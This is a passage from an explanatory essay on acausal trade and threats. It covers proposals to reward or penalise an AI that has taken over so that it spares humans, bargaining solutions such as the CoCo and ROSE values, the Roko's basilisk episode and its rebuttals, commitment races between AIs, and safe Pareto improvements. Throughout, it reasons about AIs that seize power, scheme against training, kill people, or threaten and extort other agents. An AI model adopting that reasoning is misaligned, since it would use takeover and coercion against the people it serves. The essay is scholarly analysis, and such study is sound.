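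To tell these AIs apart, humans would need to know what each would have done if nobody had been willing to reward it. A civilisation that could simulate an AI in detail might be able to find out. But an AI could have both motives. It might value the Earth at one planet and demand fifty, in which case one planet would compensate it for giving up the Earth and it would get the other forty-nine because it could kill people. An AI could also deliberately increase what it would lose by sparing people. If it knew that Matolcsi's simulators would more than make up for its losses from delay, it could plan to build its factories on Earth, even though Mars would do almost as well.

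Rewards for sparing people could even encourage an AI to seize power, since only an AI that has seized power is in a position to spare anyone. Matolcsi's survival terms include a rule to prevent this. If a highly capable AI could have schemed but deliberately lets humans train it to share their values, the simulators save a copy from before its values changed. They later revive that copy and reward it at least as well as they would an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

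Another commenter warned Matolcsi that acausal trade could be very dangerous and that he shouldn't bind himself too strongly. Matolcsi agreed not to make an unconditional promise while nobody knew how to handle blackmail, and suggested promising to go ahead only if no serious new drawbacks appeared and the pros and cons still looked roughly as they had in 2024. This would leave him free to refuse an AI that killed to get the reward, but it would also make the reward less certain for an AI that didn't.

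### Rejecting a bad offer

Refusing an offer can also look like a threat. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an unfair share of the $10 gives up money to make the proposer lose more. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked another why this isn't a threat, since the only reason to reject the money is to penalise the proposer. The other reader couldn't say. Under the definition they were discussing, rejection would be a threat if the responder did it only because the proposer cared about the money. But both players always care about the money in this game, so it is hard to say what the responder would do if the proposer didn't.

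Whether a vow counts as extortion under Armstrong's conditions depends on the baseline. Suppose the responder vows to reject anything less than $5. If the responder would otherwise have accepted $1, the vow is extortion, because it costs the proposer $4, and carrying it out would cost the proposer $9 and the responder $1. But if the baseline is that the two never play and both get nothing, the vow is not extortion, because it leaves the proposer $5 better off, and rejection takes away nothing that either of them had.

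The counterfactual test counts both players as extorters. If the proposer were known never to offer more than $1, a responder who will take whatever is available would accept it and leave the proposer $9, so by this test the proposer should ignore the responder's vow to refuse low offers. The responder should likewise refuse the $1, because a proposer who wants a deal would offer $5 to someone known never to accept less. If both players refuse threats, neither gets anything. Samin's method of sometimes accepting low offers reduces the loss, but it assumes that an even split is fair, and the players may disagree about that.

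A bargain over the Earth has much the same structure. Suppose that the Earth is worth 100 planets to humans and one planet to the AI, and ignore the weights of different worlds. Trading the Earth for any number of planets between one and 100 leaves both sides better off. If humans offer two planets and the AI kills people because it considers the offer an insult, it gives up a net gain of one planet to punish them for being stingy. Humans might reasonably call this policy a threat, though the AI might describe it as only declining a trade.

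### A bargain that threats can't shift

The two sides could avoid having to classify each proposal as an offer or a threat by adopting a rule for dividing the gains that gives neither of them much reason to make threats. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks for such a rule in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. Under an older rule, the CoCo value, each side chooses a fallback plan that maximizes its own payoff minus the other's. The two sides then do whatever produces the largest total payoff and split the improvement over their fallback plans equally. This rewards the ability to do harm, because someone who acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm to another person, and has no other use for it, can demand $500 for not using it.

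Diffractor traces the problem to the seemingly harmless assumption that having more options never hurts. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because everyone else swerves. If someone installs a wheel, other drivers will start demanding that this driver swerve some of the time.

Diffractor's first remedy was to allow only fallback plans in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. But most games have many such pairs of plans, with no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter also objected that an updateless agent can adopt any policy, including driving straight ahead whatever happens. The remedy therefore can't rest on the assumption that such a policy isn't credible.

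Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It imagines each side moving first and averages the results. The side that moves first chooses an action, then pays the other just enough to do what is best for them jointly, when it would otherwise have done what was best for itself. Let T be the largest total the two sides can achieve. Let H be the most that humans could extract by moving first, and A the most that the AI could. The AI's payoff is then

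½(T + A − H),

and humans get the rest of T.

In the example above, T is 100, because the best joint outcome is for the AI to spare the Earth. If humans can only pay, they have to give the AI the one planet it would have gained by using the Earth, so H is 99. If the AI moves first and uses the Earth, it gets one planet and humans get nothing, so A is 1. The AI's payoff is ½(100 + 1 − 99) = 1, so humans pay one planet and keep a benefit worth 99 planets.

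Now suppose that humans can harm the AI at no cost to themselves. The table shows the AI's payoff under each rule.

| Harm that humans can do to the AI | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 1 |
| 10 planets' worth, whatever the AI does | 45.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 planets' worth, whatever the AI does | −449.5 | 1 |
| 10 planets' worth, only if the AI kills people | 45.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 planets' worth, only if the AI kills people | 0 | 0.5 |

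A weapon that does the same damage whatever the AI chooses has no effect on the ROSE value. It lowers the total and the AI's selfish payoff by the same amount, so humans can't extract any more than they could without it.

Diffractor admits that conditional threats still work. If the harm comes only when the AI kills people, killing them no longer benefits the AI, so humans moving first don't have to give it anything. H rises from 99 to 100 and the AI's payoff falls to half a planet. An acausal threat is conditional by definition, so it is the kind the ROSE value resists least. But humans gain only an extra half a planet, and increasing the harm from 10 planets to 1,000 doesn't add to that. Under this rule, simulators would have some reason to threaten an AI but no reason to prefer torture to a milder penalty. If both sides became skilled at conditional threats, Diffractor expects the result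 to be roughly what they would get by tossing a coin to decide who gets their way.

The ROSE value doesn't fully avoid the baseline problem, because the split it gives depends on when the bargaining starts. A commenter gave the example of a baker who spends $1 on ingredients. Before baking, the baker can hold out for $1.01. Once the loaf exists and the only alternative is to throw it away, the ROSE value gives the baker one cent. An AI that had already moved its factories to Mars to avoid harming people would be in a similar position. It would have little left to gain from using the Earth, so humans would owe it almost nothing. Diffractor has since reported finding another rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, though the rule still needs a lot of work.

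## What the Roko's basilisk episode shows about acausal threats

Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010, is the best-known acausal threat. In it, a future AI threatens people who could have helped create it but didn't, whereas in Nelson's threat, humans threaten an AI. Most people who have examined the basilisk think the threat fails. But some of their reasons apply mainly to human targets, so they don't settle whether humans could deter an AI.

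### The post and the ban

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", about people who donate money to reduce existential risks such as human extinction. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed an AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Roko worried that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but didn't give all their disposable income to reduce them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make the AI more likely to exist. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, because they were best placed to predict the AI.

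LessWrong's page on the basilisk explains how the threat is supposed to work. If a donor knows the AI's program exactly, and the program treats people well only if they gave it money, the donor has a reason to pay before the AI exists. An AI that reasons causally couldn't make this threat, because it would see no point in responding to a past decision. An AI that follows a logical decision theory seemingly could, because its choice is correlated with the donor's prediction of it.

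Roko also proposed a way to escape the threat, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away any winnings. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum multiverse, the donor wins in one branch and has kept their side of the bargain.

In his reply, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He thought it obvious that people should accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had proved this formally. In his view, any trades worth making could wait for a friendly AI, which could also cancel out whatever people had done under real blackmail so that blackmailers gained nothing.

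Within four hours, Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic. Roko had mentioned that the idea gave nightmares to someone at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation behind LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had psychologically harmed some readers, and that this was reason enough to remove it even if, as he hoped, none of its ideas were true.

Roko left the site. That December he wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and put the chance that they would harm him at around 1 in 500.

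The ban also provoked an ordinary threat from one reader, who vowed that each time a moderator censored a post, they would slightly increase existential risk by emailing bloggers who might campaign for harmful regulation. According to RationalWiki's article, people at LessWrong took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky didn't yield. The ban lasted until October 2015.

### What retellings get wrong

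Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points out that Roko was arguing against building an AI like the basilisk, although many accounts present the idea as a scheme to raise money for AI research. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the design changed so that the AI couldn't use negative incentives on people trying to reduce existential risks.

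Bensinger says that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's argument, and even RationalWiki's hostile article says that the deleted comments refuted it at length. These accounts contradict another common claim, that LessWrong users believed in the basilisk. But the RationalWiki article also reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in danger, and it gives figures from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. Of 1,606 people who answered, 79.4% had never felt anxious about the basilisk, 8.8% had, and 11.8% had only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the true proportions could differ. The figures suggest that a minority did worry, though a person can feel anxious about an argument without accepting it.

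Yudkowsky's own beliefs are harder to establish. He later wrote on Reddit that he never thought Roko's version was right, but feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to readers that would justify the risk. He gave this account years afterwards, when the episode had become an embarrassment, but his 2010 comments partly support it. In them, he already doubted that anyone knew enough about a future AI to be in danger. He also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do evil, so it isn't surprising that outsiders thought he believed Roko.

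### Why the threat fails against people

The most obvious objection to the basilisk is that once the AI exists, punishing people for not having helped to create it uses up resources and changes nothing. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that this objection depends on causal decision theory. An agent that can keep a promise after the other side has done its part might also carry out a threat after the other side has refused.

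A second objection doesn't depend on the decision theory. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. Let x be the probability that a person complies if the AI really would punish refusers, and y the probability if it is only bluffing. Let b be what the AI gains from compliance, and k the cost of punishing someone who refuses. A sincere threat is worth xb − (1 − x)k to the AI and a bluff is worth yb, so the AI should be sincere only if

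(x − y)b > (1 − x)k.

A person in 2010 or today can't inspect a future superintelligence to see whether it is bluffing, so they make the same decision whether it is or not. This means x equals y, and the left side is zero. Carrying out the threat therefore gains the AI nothing, however much it wants to exist. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried to be.

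A reader of a later LessWrong post asked why the AI wouldn't punish people anyway if doing so made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. Fear of punishment may well make people more likely to cooperate, but that fear doesn't depend on whether the AI would actually carry out the threat. Punishment helps the AI only if people can tell in advance whether it would follow through.

A worried user pressed this point in a LessWrong thread whose title begins *are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal*. One reply recalled someone asking Soares whether a superintelligence could make the chance that punishment was worthwhile smaller than one in 10²⁴. Soares answered, "Flatly: yes." That figure is an opinion, but the argument depends only on people being unable to tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one.

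A person can also refuse to act on such threats, which removes the motive for making them. Refusing is easy in this case, since it means carrying on as before.

Finally, someone who wanted to obey wouldn't know which AI to obey. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an opposing AI is just as reasonable to imagine as Roko's. Such an AI might punish people for helping its rival, or resent having been created and punish everyone who contributed. This is the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to worship God in case God exists. A different god might punish people for worshipping out of prudence. Roko accepted this comparison in 2020.

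The details of Roko's scenario raise further difficulties. His AI was supposed to share humanity's considered values, and torturing people for not donating is contrary to them. If the AI arrived after its targets had died, it would have to reconstruct them from information that no longer exists, and they would have to care what happened to the reconstructions. (These last difficulties wouldn't protect someone still alive when the AI arrived.)

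### The case that it might work

In April 2026, one LessWrong user argued that none of these objections is decisive. The user replaces Roko's benevolent AI with one whose only goal is to exist in as many worlds as possible. Such an AI would be less far-fetched than Pascal's possible gods, because many people expect someone on Earth to build a superintelligence within decades. It could use fewer resources by punishing people in only a few randomly chosen worlds.

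The user also denies that people need a detailed model of the AI. Most of its mind doesn't affect whether it punishes anyone, and the part that does might follow an argument simple enough for a human to understand. If the human and the AI both work through the same argument, perhaps they must reach the same conclusion.

This is the most serious reply to the objection about bluffing, but it assumes that the AI would act on the simple argument for punishing people. There is an equally simple argument for bluffing, and a human can't tell which of them the AI would follow. The user even accepts that if the AI could rationally discard the argument for punishment, the human was wrong to find it convincing. Punishing people in fewer worlds doesn't help either, because it reduces k in the formula above but leaves x and y equal.

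The user doubts that rival AIs would make conflicting demands, because AIs that can threaten people across time could presumably also cooperate with each other. A commenter in the earlier thread had answered a similar argument by pointing out that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. AIs with opposed goals have no obvious reason to agree on which of them people should build. Even if they did agree, nobody knows which of today's actions would favour which AI.

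In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong user gives a version that needs no bargain. People might be in a simulation built by someone who gave in to the basilisk and filled the universe with observers wondering whether to do the same. If one person in 10,000 asks this question in the ordinary world, and almost every observer asks it in the simulated one, then asking it seems to favour the simulation by a factor of 10,000. But any hypothesis that fills the universe with people asking the question gets the same factor, including one where the simulators punish those who give in. The calculation therefore provides no reason to obey one set of simulators over the other. The user also acknowledges that the factor disappears on another view of self-locating belief, because exactly one observer is "me" under either hypothesis.

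The threat could also come from people. Someone might deliberately build an AI that punishes everyone who didn't contribute, and others might join in because they expected the project to succeed. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma among the builders, and the AI wouldn't need its own reason to punish people. But as a participant in the same thread on acausal extortion noted, the builders would first have to agree to build this AI instead of any other kind. It seems much easier to coordinate on not building it.

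The April 2026 post ends by noting that LessWrong users agree that the basilisk fails but disagree about why. It argues that the danger therefore remains open, and that torture is so terrible that even a 0.1% chance of it would justify speeding up AI development. But the threat works only if every step in a long argument holds, so different people can reject different steps and all be right. A small chance of punishment is also no reason to obey unless obeying makes punishment less likely. Nobody can show that it does, and only a habit of obeying could give a threatener a motive. Speeding up AI could also increase dangers for which there is far better evidence.

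The possibility that a future AI will punish you for not helping is therefore no reason to donate money, change jobs or help build an AI. Reading or thinking about the argument doesn't change this, because it doesn't let you check whether such an AI would carry out its threat.

### When the target is an AI

When a human civilisation threatens an AI, as in Nelson's scheme, the target may be far better than any human at predicting others.

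| Objection to the threat | A future AI threatens a person | A human civilisation threatens an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing gains nothing afterwards | Applies if the AI reasons causally | Applies if the simulators reason causally |
| The target can't recognise a bluff | Very strong | Weaker, and perhaps absent for a mature superintelligence |
| The threatener can't copy the target | Strong if the person has died | Weaker, because a program can be run again |
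| Rivals make opposite demands | Strong | Weaker, because the AI knows more about its likely simulators |
| The target can refuse | Applies | Applies, and the AI may be better at committing itself |

The objection about bluffing changes most when both parties are AIs. Yudkowsky allowed in 2014 that two AIs with strong knowledge of each other might be able to cooperate with confidence. He was writing about a prisoner's dilemma, but the same knowledge would help an AI recognise a sincere threat. A commenter on a later post agreed that acausal extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worried that this would stop being reassuring once powerful AIs existed.

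By the formula, the AI would need only a slight ability to spot bluffs for a sincere threat to be worth making. With the earlier figures of 1,000 planets for the Earth and one for the punishment, simulators who make a sincere threat give up half a planet on average if the AI complies half the time. The threat is worth making if the AI's ability to spot bluffs raises its probability of complying by just 1/2,000.

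Rewards need this ability too, because simulators would also like an AI to expect planets that they never hand over. If a sincere offer gives the AI ten planets each time it complies, and it complies half the time, the simulators give up five planets on average. Sincerity is worthwhile for them only if it raises the chance of compliance by at least 0.5 percentage points. That is ten times the increase the threat requires, but still a small one to expect from an AI that can predict people well. Rewarding an AI after it has spared people also gains the simulators as little as punishing one that didn't, so the first two objections to the basilisk give no reason to prefer rewards to penalties.

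However, a young AI may not be able to predict its simulators. Matolcsi's terms require it to commit early, when it would be worse at judging whether anyone in another world would keep a promise or carry out a threat. It might have to rely on what humans had written and how they usually behaved.

Those records would help with the problem of rival demands. Someone who fears the basilisk has to choose among imagined AIs with unknown goals, but an AI that has taken over knows its creators and can read what some of them planned to reward or punish. If Matolcsi is right that Earth's successors are the most likely simulators, most demands concerning humans may be to spare them, with the possible exception of demands from the AI's own later self.

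The demands also differ in size. Roko's AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income, whereas the AI in Nelson's example would have to give up only a thousandth of its reward. An AI could therefore have reason to yield at odds too low to justify a person giving up all their disposable income.

The main objection that applies to threats but not to rewards is still that an agent can adopt a policy of refusing to give in to them, and this applies to AIs too. Yudkowsky recommended that people avoid threats by not thinking about distant agents in detail, but an AI that did this would also miss those agents' offers. People lose little by leaving such trades to a future AI, but an AI that has already taken over might have to consider them itself.

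These incentives could also apply to a basilisk. RationalWiki's article notes that a basilisk couldn't be sure its power over humans was real, since a more powerful AI might be testing whether it would torture them. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggested using Nelson's idea against the basilisk by committing to build thousands of AIs that would simulate the situation and punish any AI that tortured simulated people. Someone replied that this would mean creating minds in order to punish them if they misbehaved, which is close to what the basilisk does. Offering to reward AIs that left people alone would avoid that objection.

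### Suppression and worry

LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk made it famous. The deletions removed many counterarguments, and distressed readers who couldn't discuss the idea on LessWrong wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the basilisk, and its editors mistook Roko's argument for an advertisement for Yudkowsky's research programme. In November 2014, after the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, a reader in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* suggested that the site publish its members' actual views, since RationalWiki's page was at the top of the search results.

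Yudkowsky later called removing the post a huge mistake. Bensinger thinks the response was wrong whether or not the idea was dangerous. Scolding Roko in public drew attention to the argument, which was a mistake if someone might have repaired it. If nobody could, a long ban was a poor way to teach people to handle dangerous information. But the episode doesn't prove that suppression usually fails because, as one of Bensinger's readers pointed out, nobody hears about successful censorship. The reader cited a Reddit forum that automatically removed posts about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed.

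LessWrong's moderators still encounter people frightened by the idea. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, reports that about once a month a new user posts about the basilisk or something like it. Others explain why there is nothing to fear, and the user comes back with a case the explanation didn't cover. Raemon's impression is that many of these people are caught in a loop where looking for a complete answer makes them more anxious. One commenter, who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months, found that an argument meant to reassure people had made the idea slightly scarier.

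Raemon therefore advises anxious readers to stop trying to settle the question. If acausal extortion were dangerous, thinking about it would make matters worse, and if it isn't, worrying is mostly a waste of time. Making a deal with an AI would also require simulating it well, not just vaguely imagining it, and Raemon guesses that this would take a brain the size of a planet.

Raemon suggests finding another interesting subject, sleeping, exercising and seeing friends. Someone whose friends have been dismissive could ask one of them to take the worry seriously for one or two conversations, so as to move on afterwards. Raemon also recommends seeing a therapist, and a psychiatrist if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical treatment plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. These suggestions are first guesses,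 and Raemon hadn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, but knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously and weren't troubled by extortion. A commenter adds that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help someone who is anxious about it.

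## Commitment races among would-be punishers

An AI that always refuses threats and a simulator that always carries them out can't both get their way, so each has a reason to bind itself before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could drive even very intelligent agents to make commitments they haven't thought through. The essay describes its claims as strong but weakly held, though by September 2020 Kokotajlo considered the problem one of the most important things to think about.

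### Why it pays to commit first

The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how they came to face their options. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to any credible threat, unless it expects that giving in will attract many more. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other sees this and swerves. When they divide a pie, the first to insist on a large share gets it, because the other prefers a small share to nothing.

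An agent commits first in a commitment race if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game between a human and an updateless agent that predicts people perfectly. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human can't predict the agent, but knows that it will foresee the human's number and choose the best response. The human therefore writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so the better predictor gets the smaller share.

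An AI could lose to its simulators in the same way. If it can verify that a simulator would carry out a threat, doing so puts it in the position of the agent that writes 1. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that agents could choose not to look at each other's commitments. In a game of chicken, a driver has no reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. Kokotajlo replied that other agents can still see the blindfold. Refusing to look is then also a commitment, because the agent has bound itself to act on its existing beliefs whatever the other side does.

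An agent that becomes updateless in effect makes many commitments at once, based on what it believes at that moment. If those beliefs imply that some agents will simulate it and give in to its demands, it will make demands. If they imply that other agents have already committed to demands, it may give in to those. Kokotajlo thinks agents therefore have a strong incentive to become updateless early, although they would choose better policies if they thought for longer. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

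### When commitments collide

If both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels before checking whether the other has, they crash. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar outcome in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and each can tell exactly what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming a "threat-ignorer", whom it is pointless to threaten. But one day the bomb's owner forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave refuses and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore the final threat. Defenders of causal decision theory hold a similar view about taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

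Commitments can also collide without anyone forgetting anything. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each then modifies itself to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

The Nash solution maximises the product of what the two sides gain by agreeing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For example, two AIs might be dividing a galaxy. Both value every part of it equally, but the second has no use for more than half. The Nash solution gives each AI half of the galaxy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI two-thirds and the second one-third, because each then gets two-thirds of the most it could have gained. If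 the first AI insists on two-thirds and the second on half, each considers the other a bully for demanding more than its fair share.

People rarely fight to the death over definitions of fairness, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might. An AI can bind itself permanently by changing its code, and other agents may be able to verify the change. Some AIs may be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. An AI may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would bully it for showing weakness. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky to have no way to bind herself to do it.

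### Three commitments over one planet

An AI that has taken over might face two simulators with opposite demands. One punishes AIs that kill their creators, and the other punishes AIs that spend resources on their creators, perhaps because it shares the AI's goals and thinks a planet left to humans is wasted. The AI may itself have committed to ignore threats and to punish any threatener by destroying something in the AI's own world that the threatener values.

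Suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.2 to being in the guardian's simulation, 0.2 to being in the miser's, and 0.6 to being in the real world. As in the earlier examples, sparing humans means giving up one planet in the real world, and each penalty is equivalent to losing ten planets. The table shows the AI's average gain or loss before any retaliation.

| Threats in force | AI spares humans | AI kills humans |
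|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | 0 |
| Guardian's only | −0.6 | −2 |
| Miser's only | −2.6 | 0 |
| Both | −2.6 | −2 |

The guardian's threat works on its own but fails once the miser matches it. The AI then loses at least two planets whatever it does, and it kills the humans because that is slightly less bad for it.

The outcome also depends on who commits first. Assume that each agent commits unless it has learned something that makes its commitment pointless, and that nobody foresees later commitments. Retaliating against a threatener uses up one of the AI's planets in the real world, so the AI doesn't retaliate against threats it knew about before it committed.

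| Order of commitment | What happens | Humans | AI's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Neither simulator makes a threat | Die | 0 |
| Guardian, AI, miser | The AI yields to the guardian and commits to ignoring later threats, so the miser gives up | Live | −0.6 |
| Guardian, miser, AI | The AI yields to the miser, and the guardian punishes it | Die | −2 |
| Miser, AI, guardian | The AI does what it would have done anyway and commits to ignoring later threats, so the guardian gives up | Die | 0 |
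| Miser, guardian, AI | The guardian sees that its penalty is too small and gives up | Die | 0 |
| All in ignorance of each other | The AI kills the humans, the guardian punishes it, and it retaliates against both simulators | Die | −3.2 |

The humans survive only if the AI knows of the guardian's threat, but not the miser's, when it commits. If all three commit without knowing of the others' commitments, the AI loses two planets to the guardian's penalty and another 1.2 by retaliating against both simulators. The guardian uses resources to punish the AI but fails to save the humans, while the miser gets what it demanded. Ignoring threats can't keep the AI safe here, because whatever it does defies one of the simulators.

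The simulators could also try to outdo each other. If the guardian's penalty is G planets and the miser's is M, the AI spares the humans when

0.2G > 0.6 + 0.2M,

which means that G must exceed M by more than three. Against a penalty of ten planets, the guardian has to threaten more than 13. The miser can then raise its own threat, and the AI's losses grow whichever of them prevails.

Matolcsi's view of who the simulators are would suggest that misers may be much rarer than guardians. If the AI gives a weight of only 0.05 to the miser and 0.75 to the real world, it would expect to lose 1.25 planets by sparing humans and two by killing them, so the guardian would win. But the miser could still win by raising its penalty above 25 planets, because a larger threat can make up for a lower probability.

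### Rival rewards

If the guardian and the miser offered rewards instead, they would be bidding against each other. If each offers ten planets and the weights are the original ones, sparing humans is worth 1.4 planets to the AI and killing them is worth two. The guardian again has to outbid the miser by more than three planets, so rewards don't make the contest easier for it to win.

But the AI gains no matter who wins the auction, and the losing bidder keeps its planets. If the guardian offers 14 planets without knowing about the miser's ten, the AI spares the humans and comes out 2.2 planets ahead. At worst, the guardian gives up more planets than it needed to. A simulator also can't bid more than it owns, but it might be able to make a penalty far worse without owning anything more, at least if the AI can suffer.

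Rewards can still lead to a commitment race over how many planets the AI gets for sparing humans. In the earlier case, the Earth is worth 100 planets to humans and one to the AI. If humans have bound themselves to give no more than two planets, and the AI has bound itself to accept no fewer than 50, they can't make a deal that would have benefited both. The AI and the humans who kept control are then no worse off than if nobody had made an offer, whereas when conflicting threats are carried out, everyone who made them is worse off. The humans in the AI's power die in either case.

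The bidders might be able to act together. *Acausal normalcy* describes a society of civilisations that each have some influence over what the whole society values. They can agree on norms and promote them by refusing certain kinds of trade, much like an embargo. Several guardians could therefore combine their offers, and civilisations that objected to rewarding an AI for killing humans could refuse to deal with any AI that accepted such rewards. The miser's allies could do the same, so this helps humans only if most civilisations would prefer them to live.

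### Waiting before a commitment becomes final

One way to prevent collisions is to give agents time to withdraw. A protocol called Boomerang has three main rules:

- Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent can decide to withdraw it.
- Each agent submits its final decision in encrypted form before the period ends and reveals it afterwards, so nobody can gain by showing early that they won't back down.
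- An agent may make its decision depend on another's only if its own tentative period ends later.

In a game of Chicken, Alice throws out her steering wheel one second after the start. Bob throws out his a second later, before he has seen what she did. Under Boomerang, both have a minute to reconsider. Because Bob was second, he can decide to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice doesn't, so Bob swerves and they avoid a crash.

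A further rule lets them improve on this hasty result. If Alice gains 10 by driving straight and Bob loses 20 by swerving into a shrubbery, Bob could instead offer to stop, announce that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would lose only 1.

Boomerang needs a trusted record of when each agent committed. Commitments made outside the system must also be harder to make or less convincing, or agents could use them to avoid the waiting period. AIs on Earth might meet these conditions through a shared computer network or an international body. Agents in different possible worlds have no shared record, and nobody could stop the guardian from binding itself in private.

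Each of them would have to choose to hold back. Kokotajlo later suggested that an AI could resolve not to think in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain. This small early commitment would let the AI become wiser before making large ones. But Matolcsi's simulators reward an AI for committing to spare humans before it becomes much smarter. That commitment is also hasty, though it binds the AI to very little. It could also protect humans from the miser, who has no reason to threaten an AI that can no longer change its mind.

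### Whether updateless agents still need to race

Some of Kokotajlo's readers doubted that an updateless AI would need to rush to make commitments. When it encountered a threat, it could ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the possibility beforehand, and then do that. It would gain as much as if it had committed early, and could also use everything it had worked out since.

Kokotajlo answered that it is hard to say exactly what the AI should imagine. Its present intelligence includes much that it has learned, such as the fact that agents make threats of this kind. To work out what it would have committed to earlier, it has to decide which knowledge to leave out, and that choice could change the policy it arrives at.

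Updateless agents can also crash because they began with the wrong beliefs. With the payoffs in Samin's version of Chicken (5 for winning, −1 for giving way and −100 for a crash), going straight is the better policy for a driver who gives the other a probability p of swerving if

5p − 100(1 − p) > −(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 95%. Two updateless drivers who both start out that confident will both go straight. Neither will reconsider on seeing that the other has no steering wheel, because their policies already covered that case and seemed worth the risk.

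Drivers who updated on what they saw would swerve, but then anyone could exploit them by committing first. An agent therefore faces a trade-off between responding well to others and being hard to exploit. One critic of updatelessness argues that no decision procedure can avoid this trade-off for every possible set of starting beliefs, though it may matter little in many real situations. DiGiovanni (2023) similarly concludes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that being updateless seems to prevent commitments that overlook basic contingencies, but agents can still end up with incompatible demands because they have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's.

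### Making conflict less harmful

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, published a research agenda on limiting the damage if AIs make incompatible demands. The agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and they can keep making the same demands.

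The agenda describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before finding out that the other has too. They could promise to back down if their demands proved incompatible, but each might fear that the other would exploit this promise by asking for more.

They could instead bargain as before, but agree to simulate a war if bargaining fails and accept the result. Or they could agree on a less destructive way to fight. In another of the Center's examples, one AI demands half the say over the values of a future superintelligence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause to its strategy that applies only if the other has a matching one. Under these clauses, if neither gives way, both try to take over but leave the device alone.

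A surrogate goal gives threateners something harmless to threaten, which was also the aim of the restaurant experiments described earlier. An AI could adopt a new goal and care about it slightly more than its existing ones. It must be as likely to give in to a threat against the new goal as to an equally credible threat against its original goals. If threats against the new goal are slightly easier to carry out, threateners will switch to them, and failed bargaining won't harm the AI's original goals.

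In the three-way case, the AI could come to hate a meaningless string of digits, and the simulators could threaten to write that string down rather than threaten to withhold planets. If all three then committed without knowing about each other, the AI's original goals would lose 1.2 planets instead of 3.2. They would lose nothing if the AI also made its retaliation harmless.

But the humans would still die. A surrogate goal leaves the AI as likely to yield as before, and in this case it doesn't yield to the guardian. It kills the humans because it wants their planet, so making the threats harmless doesn't help the humans. A surrogate goal would help them if the AI meant to kill them only in retaliation.

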